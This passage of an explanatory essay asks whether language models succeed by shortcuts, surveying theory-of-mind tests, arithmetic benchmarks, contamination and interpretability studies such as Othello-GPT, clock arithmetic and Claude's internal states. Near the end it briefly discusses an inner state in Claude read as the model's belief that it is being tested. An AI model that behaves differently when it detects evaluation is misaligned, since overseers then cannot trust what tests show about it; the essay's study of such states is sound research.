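Its engineers could assemble a small set of scans with equal numbers from ill people with the marker, ill people without it, healthy people with it and healthy people without it, then retrain only the network's last layer on that set. This method, deep feature reweighting, assumes that the network can already detect lesions and just gives the marker too much weight. They could instead retrain the network with extra weight on the group it classifies worst, such as ill people without a marker. Or they could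 find the direction in the network's vectors that corresponds to the marker and remove it, which works only if that direction has little to do with lesions. All three methods require the engineers to know which scans have a marker.

In counterfactual knowledge distillation, a program alters each scan just enough to change the network's answer, and an expert reviews the result. If erasing a marker on the scan changes the answer from "ill" to "healthy", the expert will object that the patient still has a lesion. The engineers then add the altered scan to the training data with the label "ill", so that the marker predicts illness less reliably.

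Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared such methods under difficult conditions. A typical case had 1,000 images, and the cue matched the label in 98% of them. Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved the networks most consistently, though Sidney Bender helped invent it. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than those that don't. The automatic sorting of heat maps, which had worked well on the horse photographs, had trouble when the cue was complex or the exceptions were very rare.

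Rare exceptions also make it hard to know whether a repair has worked. The researchers set aside 200 of the 1,000 images for choosing between versions of a network. When the cue matched the label in 98% of the images, only four of these 200 were exceptions, the equivalent of two ill people without a marker and two healthy people with one. A network that still relied entirely on the marker could score 98% on them, and a repaired one that had learned to look for lesions might well score less.

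## Whether current language models succeed for the wrong reasons

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that language models had spontaneously acquired a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. His evidence was that they passed a test psychologists use with young children. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) asked whether the models passed by relying on incidental cues, as Clever Hans had when he appeared to do arithmetic.

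In the best-known version of the test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to her own box. The child has to say where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. GPT-4 was right 97.5% of the time on stories of this type that Kosinski had used. Shapira and colleagues then changed the stories as Ullman had suggested, so that the person in the question would know where the object was.

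| Version of the story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% |
| Somebody trustworthy tells the character about the move | 83.3% |
| The question is about a different person | 68.8% |
| The containers are transparent | 0% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 0% |

A model following a rule such as "people look where they left things" would answer every original story correctly and fail when the object is in plain view, which matches the top score and the two zeros. But it would also fail when somebody tells the character about the move, and GPT-4 usually got those stories right. GPT-4 evidently took account of what a character had heard, but not of what she could see.

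An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with objects on top. This doesn't necessarily mean it understood more than GPT-4, because a system that always named the object's real location would get both kinds of altered story right and every original story wrong.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for GPT-4's mistakes. People rarely write stories in which somebody looks for something and finds it where she expected, so the surprising version is more common in the training text. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail of a question, including a misleading label, as important.

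### What GPT-4 was missing

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the exact step where the models went wrong. In one of their stories, a container of ice cream is labeled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. If the container is transparent, the answer should be ice cream. GPT-4 got such stories right only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then spelled out one missing step at a time, running each of 14 stories 20 times.

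| What the transparent-container story also says | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. The model apparently failed to infer that Anna would look at the container and recognise the ice cream. The version about recognising the label is a useful control because it is as long as the successful version and differs from it by only a word or two.

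Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but fell short of a robust, human-like theory of mind. The second claim seems better supported than the first. Once GPT-4 is told that Anna recognises the ice cream, it has little left to infer about what she believes. Working out what somebody knows from what is in front of them is also a large part of having a theory of mind, so if GPT-4 couldn't do that, the failure was significant.

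### Models that reason before they answer

Experiments on small models had given some reason to expect that reasoning would help. Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2023), in *HANS, are you clever?*, moved the right option to the top or the bottom of multiple-choice questions. On a set of questions about social situations, Alpaca scored 48.2% with the options in their usual order, 8.5 points more when the right one came first, and 18.6 points less when it came last. When the four models were asked to think step by step, the position of the right answer affected the scores of two of them, Llama 2 and Vicuna, much less.

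Developers have since trained models to reason this way without being asked. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several of these models on altered false-belief stories. They wrote new stories because the models might have been trained on Ullman's, which had been online since 2023. The test had one story for each of seven alterations and two questions per story, with half a point for a nearly right answer.

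| Model | Five other alterations (out of 10) | Transparent container, object moved (out of 2) | Object on top, object moved (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The models had improved on most of the alterations but still failed the two on which GPT-4 had scored zero. In one of these, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. The summary of Claude's reasoning lists these events correctly, calls the story "a classic false belief task", and concludes that Adu will look on the chest.

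This looks very much like a shortcut, in which the model identifies the type of story and gives the answer that usually goes with it. De Haan and colleagues instead think the difficulty is having to picture the room to notice that the flower is in plain view. Both explanations may be right, since a system that can't picture the room has little to stop it from relying on the familiar type of story. Two stories are too few to decide between the explanations. The researchers also didn't test the stories on people, some of whom might well say that Adu would glance at the chest first.

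Claude's mistakes without reasoning include one with an odd resemblance to Hans. Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained Nike shoes. When the researchers asked why, it replied "You're right to question this!" and gave the correct answer. They take this as evidence that the model could solve the problem but didn't reliably find the solution. Perhaps it could, but the question may also have worked as a hint that something was wrong, as the questioner's head did for Hans. (They asked the same question after right answers too, so it wasn't a reliable hint.)

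Larger tests show a similar weakness. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a 2025 study by Kim and others, which used reworded Sally-and-Anne stories. In some stories the character is mistaken about where the object is, and in others she is right.

| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
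| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it became almost perfect at stories about mistaken characters but much worse at the other stories, so its average stayed the same. It seems to have become more likely to treat characters as mistaken, whether or not they were. A test containing only false beliefs, like Kosinski's, would have shown a large improvement. Longer reasoning didn't have this effect on o1, so the pattern doesn't hold for all reasoning models. All the models in this table date from 2024 or early 2025.

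### Playing against an opponent

When a story has a fixed answer, a model may get it right because it has learned what such stories look like. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play games instead. In the "inspection game", an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. The models and 67 people played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a computer program that accounted for how its choices would affect the employee's expectations, so a player who fell into a habit would do worse.

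GPT-5 earned about as much as the people. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less, but all three improved when they had to predict the employer's next move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1 then caught up with the people.

Sohail and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that these models did better because they had started to think about their opponent. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both models earned far more than before, which accurate prediction can't explain. Players who switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models harder to exploit.

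The evidence for GPT-5 is better. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, it faced three opponents that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted to each and outperformed the 184 human players. The game used arbitrary letters instead of "rock", "paper" and "scissors" to avoid biases that models show with those words. A memorised answer doesn't help against an opponent who reacts to what you do, although a model may have been trained on a good deal of writing about strategy.

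These results don't carry over to every game. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models did much worse when they had to use theory of mind in a repeated game than when they only had to answer questions about it.

### The same problem with different numbers

Mathematics makes alterations easier to control, because one can change the numbers in a problem and keep the method. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, into templates. They used these to produce 50 versions of each problem with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models on them. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers suspected that some of the originals were in the training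 data. They also proposed that the models were copying steps from similar problems in that data rather than reasoning logically.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and found a reliable change in only eight. With 100 original questions, a model that can solve 80% of such problems will often score anywhere from 72 to 88 by chance. The 50 versions of a problem also aren't independent evidence, since if one version is hard for a model, the others probably are too.

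They also found that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones, though Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep them in the same range. This difference explained half of the remaining cases. It also weakens a seemingly impressive result, that 21 of the 25 models scored unusually well on the original questions. If those questions had easier numbers, every model would benefit, so the agreement between models would be little evidence of leaks.

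Długosz and colleagues' data don't establish that the other 12 models were affected, but they don't show that those models were unaffected either. The study also left out OpenAI's models. Still, the general claim that language models fail when the numbers change looks much weaker than it did in 2024. Errors with larger numbers also don't necessarily show a lack of understanding, since a person can get 7 × 8 right and 67 × 84 wrong and still know what multiplication is.

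Their criticism doesn't apply to the most striking result in the original paper. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a remark that seems relevant but isn't, much as a problem about how many apples somebody picked might mention that five were rather small. Scores dropped by up to 65%. School problems seldom include a number that you don't need, so the rule "use every number" works on the usual test but fails here. The models still had difficulty after seeing worked examples that contained similar irrelevant remarks, so it isn't enough to say that they reasonably assumed, as people might, that the remark was there for a purpose. The best models in the study date from 2024, so it doesn't show how later models would do.

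Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the difference between reasoning and pattern matching to the Chinese Room argument. The comparison is misleading because Searle's man would handle the small apples as well as any native speaker.

### Leaked answers

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when the training data include much of the internet, and outsiders usually can't check for it because companies keep the data secret. Shapira and colleagues point out, however, that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests that includes one of the six theory-of-mind sets they used.

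Contamination and shortcuts are different faults. Newly written questions can expose a student who knows only the answers to an exam he has already seen, but not the student who always picks the longest option. Keller and Eisenmann describe how Kosinski, in his later work, had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks, on which GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-olds. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have been remembering the wording, but it may still have known how stories of that kind end. Another group wrote a wider theory-of-mind test from scratch, and GPT-4 scored about ten points below people on every task.

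Some results are hard to explain by memorisation or superficial cues. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. The organisers set new problems each year, so the models had no answers to remember. Contestants also have to write out proofs, which examiners can check line by line. A correct proof includes the reasons for its conclusion, unlike a horse's nine taps, which may have nothing to do with arithmetic. It is hard to think of a superficial cue that would lead a system to produce one valid step after another on an unfamiliar problem.

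Training on thousands of older problems no doubt helped, as it helps human contestants. Teachers hope their students will learn a method from examples and then use it on something new. The result would mean less if a model had made many attempts and somebody had picked the good one, because part of the credit would then belong to that person.

A problem that was open when the model attempted it is even better evidence, because nobody had an answer that could leak. Specialists still have to check that the proof is right, which can take a long time if the argument is long. They also have to check that the problem was really open, since the people who list open problems may have missed a solution in an old paper. Even then, a solved problem only shows what the system can do in that branch of mathematics, and not whether it knows what Adu will notice when he comes home.

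### What a failed test proves

People who use altered tests against language models usually argue in this way:

1. Anything that had the ability would pass the altered test.
2. The model fails it.
3. Therefore the model doesn't have the ability.

The problem is with the opening premise, because people can also fail to use knowledge they have. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" even though they know it was Noah, because the question sounds like one they have heard before. If a language model made this mistake, someone would call it pattern matching. That would be a fair description of the human mistake too, but it wouldn't show that these people lack knowledge of the Bible.

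Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence (what somebody knows or is able to do) from performance (what they actually do on an occasion). Someone who is tired or distracted, or who misreads the question, may perform far below their competence. A 2025 review cited in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* argues that many evaluations of theory of mind confuse the two. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns that deliberately tricky stories may test general reasoning more than theory of mind, even though its co-author Ullman started the trend of using them.

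The distinction between ability and performance can become an excuse, because if every failure is a problem of performance, no result could ever show that a model lacks an ability. Von Osten used more or less the same defence for Hans when he said that the horse was playing pranks. To support the claim that a model has an ability despite failing, a researcher has to name the obstacle, remove it, and show that the ability appears. Pi and colleagues did this with the transparent containers, although their most successful version also removed much of the task.

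Shapira and colleagues say that failing a single theory-of-mind task shows that a model lacks theory of mind in general, while passing one proves nothing. They are right about passing, but if a single failure were enough to rule out theory of mind, few adults would have it, since nearly everybody sometimes misjudges what another person knows. Their more useful finding is that GPT-4's ability was unreliable in a specific and predictable way.

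Comparing models with people should help separate ordinary slips from real gaps in understanding, but *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only 17 of 49 studies had compared the two on the same task. When researchers do test both, the conditions often differ. In the inspection game, for example, people had four seconds to choose and then saw the result for three seconds, while the models received a written history of the game.

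People sometimes get advantages too. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), participants had to give characters false beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. One way to make Olivia wrong about where a laptop is would be to let her see it in the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop. The researchers explained this example and gave tips, including that characters believe only what they observe directly. Participants then had up to five attempts, with feedback, at each of two practice tasks. Anyone who still failed was sent home early with less money, so those who remained had been selected for understanding the rules. If a model gets only a bare question and one attempt, it would be unfair to conclude from a lower score that it lacks an ability the people had.

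Another reason not to use people as the only standard is that a model might track beliefs by a method unlike ours. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* distinguishes a system that gives the same answers as people from one that reaches them by the same computation, and recommends paying more attention to the computation. That makes sense if the aim is to learn about human minds or to predict where a model will go wrong. But an unfamiliar method isn't necessarily a trick. Hans's method was flawed because it failed when nobody nearby knew the answer. That objection doesn't apply to a method that works wherever the ability should work, even if no human has ever used it.

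### The answer depends on the task

Other tests of reasoning give mixed evidence about whether a model understands or cheats. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, a 2026 paper that promotes a rival kind of neural network, tested GPT-5 on the 256 classic forms of syllogism in four different wordings. It reports that GPT-5's verdicts were all correct only when long strings of random symbols replaced the ordinary words. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a model that relied on familiar content. But about one in ten of those correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation, which included a diagram showing classes as overlapping circles. In those cases GPT-5 may have been right for the wrong reasons, or it may have had a sound method and drawn the circles badly.

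Language models show the opposite weakness with everyday conditionals. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, including GPT-5, with 313 people in four languages. In one item, Mary says Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he doesn't mow it. Asked whether Paul got the money, people tend to say no, because they take Mary to mean "only if". Strictly, she didn't say that, and Paul might have earned the €50 by cooking dinner. Some models followed the strict logic perfectly and missed what Mary implied, while others applied one interpretation to every sentence. Models trained to reason did no better at this than the rest.

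Hans was very good at reading people but couldn't calculate. A model that gets the logic of Mary's promise right but misses her obvious meaning has nearly the opposite problem. The researchers scored "no" as correct, so a low score here means that a model answers differently from people, though its answers may be logically right.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that old information interferes with newer updates much more in language models than in people, and that models tend to stick to a learned pattern after the situation has changed. Reordering the options, adding an irrelevant detail or rewording the question can change a model's answer. Models that pass the standard theory-of-mind tests still fail easily when the tests are changed slightly, and they do worse than people at keeping track of what several speakers know in a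 long conversation. Much of the evidence comes from models of 2023 to 2025, so newer models may no longer have some of these failures.

Several of these failings are also human. Song and colleagues include anchoring, in which an early number or suggestion pulls later judgements towards it, and they trace such biases partly to the human writing that the models learned from. Anchoring therefore doesn't show that a model understands less than we do. Interference from outdated information is stronger evidence of that, because people given the same task suffer from it much less.

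The Clever Hans objection is strongest where a simple rule would get the same score. It applies fully to high scores on ordinary false-belief stories, which are not convincing evidence of understanding by themselves. It was still a good explanation of why GPT-5 and its contemporaries failed on stories in which the character can see the object, though the evidence comes from very few stories. It has become a poor explanation of how models perform when the numbers in school arithmetic problems are changed, although irrelevant remarks did expose something like a shortcut in the models of 2024. It explains little about GPT-5's play in rock-paper-scissors and almost nothing about a correct new proof. A single model may write a sound proof and still wrongly predict which piece of furniture Adu will go to.

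## What has been found inside the models

Two taxi drivers may take the same routes through a city, one because he has learned a map and the other because he has memorised what to do at every corner for every destination. A passenger can't tell which driver he has until a street closes. Good answers from a language model leave the same doubt about its method, at least until somebody devises a test that only one method would pass.

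Researchers can read and change any number inside a neural network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from these numbers how the network produces its answers.

### Reading a state and changing it

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to detect something from the activations alone, for example whether a text is about politics. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations, as a classic artificial neuron does with its inputs, and outputs "yes" if the total is high enough.

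If a probe works on new texts, the activations contain the information it detects, but the network may not use that information. You can find a tree's age by counting its rings, although the tree has no use for the count. A probe is also a trained classifier, so it can learn shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, warn that a probe meant to detect politicians may instead learn to detect politics in general, or people, unless researchers choose the contrasting examples carefully.

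Intervention avoids much of this difficulty. Researchers change an inner state and predict what the network will then do, as Pfungst did when he deliberately moved his head and predicted where Hans would stop. If the state only correlated with the answer, changing it would not change the answer. The prediction has to be specific, because damaging almost any part of a network will change its output somehow.

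### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which squares are black.

In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, it learned to produce legal moves almost every time. The researchers had removed every game that began with a particular opening from the training data, a quarter of all possible games, and the model could still produce legal moves in those games. It therefore couldn't have been reciting games it had seen.

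Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the board in the model's activations. Linear probes did badly at telling black from white. Probes that were small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%, but probes that powerful might have done some of the reconstruction themselves. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues tried linear probes again, this time looking for "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were right about nearly every square. Sorting the discs this way suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is then the same whoever's turn it is.

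Both teams also altered the activations to flip a disc's colour or remove a disc, and the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li compares the model to a crow that sits outside a window while two friends play Othello and call out their moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves too, and the friends find seeds on its perch, laid out like the discs on their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement.

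Othello-GPT resembles the driver with the map in this respect, but in other ways it resembles the driver who memorised corners. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that the model used a large collection of local rules. One rule updated particular squares only when somebody played A4 and certain neighbouring squares were occupied. Others favoured moves that are common late in a game, such as edge moves. Nanda and colleagues had noticed that the model seemed to rely less on its inner board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

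These findings are compatible with the interventions. A crowd of assistants could keep a large display board accurate if each followed a few rules about one part of it, and anyone who consulted the board would be using a correct picture of the game. But nothing ensures that the assistants' rules fit together, and in a rare position that no rule covers, the board would be wrong and nobody would notice. The driver who memorised corners would also become more like the driver with the map if he learned what to do at each corner when each street was closed. The coherence of a network's model of a game or a city is therefore partly a matter of degree, and an unfamiliar disruption tests it better than any number of ordinary trips.

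### Addition on a clock

Another 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues found a single general method in a very small network. They trained it on clock arithmetic. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Their clock had 113 positions, numbered from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 came to 13 instead of 126. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, few enough for a network to memorise, so Levesque's argument that a table of answers wouldn't fit in the room doesn't apply here.

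At first the network memorised, getting all its training sums right but doing badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums suddenly rose to nearly 100%, a change researchers call "grokking".

The researchers worked out what the network had learned to do. It turns each number into an angle, so 55 becomes 55/113 of a full turn and 71 becomes 71/113. Together these make 126/113 of a turn, which ends in the same place as 13/113. The network never has to subtract 113, because going round the circle does it. It then scores each possible answer *c* by how close it is to that place. For the sum *a* + *b*, the score depends on

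cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* sets how fast the circle turns. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1.000, but the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to be safe. The network solves this by using five circles with different speeds and combining their scores. On a circle turning fifty times as fast, 14 would score −0.94. Fast circles also give high scores to some wrong answers farther away, but only 13 does well on all five.

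Nanda and colleagues then switched off different parts of the network at various stages of training. They found that the method had formed before the jump in accuracy, which came when a training penalty on large weights cleared away the memorised sums. For a while, the network contained a way of adding that its test scores didn't reflect. People who defend a model by saying that it has an ability but fails to use it can rarely prove this, but these researchers could, by switching off everything except the method and testing what was left.

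### Recall and addition in Claude

Finding a method in a commercial model is much harder, because such a model does thousands of different things. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Šekrst and Geld describe how an inner state for Texas became active before the model answered. When the researchers replaced this inner state with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only learned that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin", the replacement would not have produced that answer.

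To find the internal state representing Texas, Lindsey and colleagues had trained a more readable network to imitate Claude, so their diagram, strictly speaking, shows the imitation's steps. Šekrst and Geld think the intervention reduces this problem without removing it. The original model gave the answer "Sacramento", but the states the researchers changed still came from the imitation.

Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining partial results, according to Beckmann and Queloz. One part of the network estimates that the total is around 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and another that it ends in 95. The estimate rules out 195 and the endings rule out 92, so together the parts produce 95. Schools don't teach this method, but it is a method of adding, and unlike Hans, Claude doesn't need somebody nearby who knows the answer.

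Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that a language model's explanation of how it added has little to do with how it got the result. They compare this to "choice blindness", in which people explain a choice they did not make. Most adults also couldn't say how they know that 7 + 5 is 12, and might describe counting on their fingers if pressed.

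The mismatch makes a model's explanations poor evidence for or against its understanding. When GPT-5 gave a correct verdict on a syllogism but drew the circles wrongly, it was unclear whether it had a sound method that it couldn't describe. The addition case shows that a language model can have such a method. For the same reason, a chatbot's claim that it does or doesn't understand is weak evidence about what goes on inside it.

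### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for unspoken steps in newer Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which small change to the activations would make the model most likely to output that word, immediately or later. Averaging the results over a thousand texts gave them a direction in the activations for each word. If the activations point strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is ready to output "spider", even if it never does.

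Researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations and left everything else the same, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The model seems to work out the animal first and then how many legs it has. Swapping the unspoken middle step, such as the animal, took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. The researchers compared the two swaps because the direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case swapping the animal would have changed the answer directly.

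On 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for such a specific prediction, but many swaps failed. In a related experiment, swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present. One reason might be that the method can find only concepts with a one-token name.

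The same technique revealed planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". "Fight" was already present in the activations at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model was choosing words to suit an ending it hadn't reached. Predicting the next token of a poem well may require working out where the line is going. Keller and Eisenmann argue that critics who dismiss language models because training only rewards them for predicting the next token misunderstand what such training can produce.

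Another experiment shows why reading a model's internal state is weaker evidence than changing it. The researchers gave Claude various tasks with a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
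| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the activations in every kind of task, but it made no difference when Claude continued the passage or looked for a change of language. The model must have used some other record of the language for those tasks. Someone who had only read the activations would have wrongly concluded that "Spanish" mattered in every task.

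Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses a small set of inner states for reasoning and report, while most of its processing goes on without them. To test this, they removed the ten most active word directions throughout a band of layers. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative hardly changed. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

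They call this set of states a "global workspace", after a theory of how the brain makes some information widely available, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels but note that feedback loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, and that a language model largely lacks such loops. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models, though in the *External commentary* Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on a model with public weights.

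A more important limit for the question of understanding is that the method lists words without showing how they fit together. The list would include "judge", "called" and "lawyer" whether the judge called the lawyer or the lawyer called the judge, and BERT ignored this same difference in the HANS sentences. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that their models represent such relations in a way that a list of words can't show.

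### Descriptions that only identify

Another recent tool, the "natural-language autoencoder", describes activations in whole sentences. It uses two altered copies of the model under study. One turns a set of activations into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activations close to the originals.

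Šekrst and Geld object that this rewards descriptions for identifying an inner state, whether or not they explain what the state does. "The green book by the window" may be all a librarian needs to fetch the right book, but it doesn't describe the plot. The training also penalizes drifting too far from ordinary writing, so the descriptions will be fluent even when wrong.

Besides checking that they could rebuild the activations, the tool's developers tested whether editing a description could change Claude's output. In one case, the description of Claude's activations as it planned a rhyme mentioned an intention to end the line with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt the activations from both versions, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results show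 a causal connection but argue that the state's exact nature remains open. In another case, the developers interpreted a state as the model's belief that somebody was testing it, but a state that registered only that the prompt looked artificial would have responded the same way to everything they tried.

This objection is good and applies to other interventions too. Researchers can answer it by finding a case where the two interpretations lead to different predictions. For example, they could give a model a realistic prompt that turns out to be a test, and an odd-looking prompt that plainly comes from a real user. A belief about being tested should be active only for the realistic prompt.

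### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have several kinds of understanding. They start from a common view in philosophy that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of understanding.

| Level | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | One inner state for the Golden Gate Bridge |
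| State-of-the-world | Concepts, to form facts that may change | The board in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule that produces them all | The rotations in clock arithmetic |

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found an internal state in Claude 3 Sonnet corresponding to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. They then fixed the state at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." This shows that the state influences the output, though such an extreme setting is a poor guide to what the state does in an ordinary conversation.

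They had found the state with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations into a few components at a time. These components need checking because Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can also produce interpretable components from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side and vary greatly in sophistication. Some reproduce training text, some apply shallow rules, and some do what the three levels require, so Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that a model understands whatever it gets right. In one study, researchers found a part of a model that handled the logic of syllogisms correctly, but other parts that responded to the content could override it. Silly premises therefore led to errors, and the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about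 apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

People are also more willing to accept an argument when they believe its conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice and correct this bias, and that people look for a few principles to replace many separate rules. In their view, language models seem to lack any such overall control, so we should trust a model less than a person who gives equally good answers.

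Their top level has its own difficulty, because an ordinary clock also adds by rotation. If you move the hour hand forward nine hours from twelve and then another five, it points to two, but nobody thinks the clock understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its method by compressing thousands of examples, while a clockmaker built the method into the clock. But then, as on Dretske's view, an exact copy of the network that somebody typed in by hand would not understand. They could instead say that understanding requires many connections, in which case a network that does nothing but clock arithmetic understands very little. The second answer seems better, but it means that reaching the top level doesn't by itself show that a system understands much.

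### Tricks, methods and more syntax

Evidence from inside a model can settle a Clever Hans objection to a particular answer. The suspicion that Claude had merely associated Dallas with Austin was a claim about its method, and the swap with California refuted it. For the syllogisms, the evidence supports the objection, because the researchers found the parts that responded to irrelevant content. But such findings don't transfer from one task to another. The Dallas experiment doesn't explain why other models predicted that Adu would look for his flower on the chest when the flower was in plain view.

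The same methods might help there. Researchers could look for a state that represents what Adu can see when he walks in, and strengthen it. If the model then gave the right answer, it would have been missing only that step, as GPT-4 seemed to be in Pi and colleagues' stories about the transparent container. If the answer stayed the same, that would suggest the model had recognised a familiar kind of story and was ignoring the details.

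Searle would call all these findings more syntax. Schank's SAM already had inner representations that its programmers could inspect, and Searle still denied that it understood stories. The man in the room could carry out the Dallas experiment by changing some numbers on his scratch paper. His answer would change from Austin to Sacramento, and he wouldn't know that he had written about a city.

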